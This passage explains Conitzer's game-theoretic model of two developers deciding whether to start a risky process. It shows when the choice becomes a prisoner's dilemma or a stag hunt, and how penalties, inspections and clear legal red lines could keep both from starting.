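| Damage *r* | If the risks add up | If a second start adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both gain | Both start, and both gain |
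| 3/4 | Both start, and both lose | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Both start or neither does, depending on what each expects |

The last case is what game theorists call a stag hunt. Conitzer explains it with two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if the other did not, because the danger is too great. If one lights candles anyway, the other's choice no longer affects whether the house burns down, so the other may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer suggests that people could drift into this situation by habit if they had lit small candles for years and then only large ones were on sale.

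The truth probably lies between the two versions, as Conitzer says. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a stag hunt when *r* is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, neither party should start, regardless of what the other does.

These games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise is not enough, because each party gains by breaking it. When *r* is 3/4, the gain is 1/4, so the penalty for starting would have to exceed 1/4. In a stag hunt, neither party wants to start alone, but each must be confident that the other will wait. If *r* is 3/2 and a second start adds no risk, waiting is better for a party only if it thinks the chance of the other starting is below one in three. Inspections that lower this estimate could keep both from starting, even without a penalty.

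A clear legal definition would help here too. Conitzer observes that companies may never face a single decision to begin, because development happens in small steps, but a well-defined red line could create one. Each party would then know what it had agreed not to do and what to look for in the other.

The model leaves out that there are more than two developers, that they would not suffer equally, and that they disagree about *r*. If one believes *r* is 1/4 and another believes it is 3/2, the optimist will start in either version of the game. Evidence that both accept could bring their estimates closer, but nobody can measure *r* directly without starting the process, so most of that evidence would have to come from smaller experiments.
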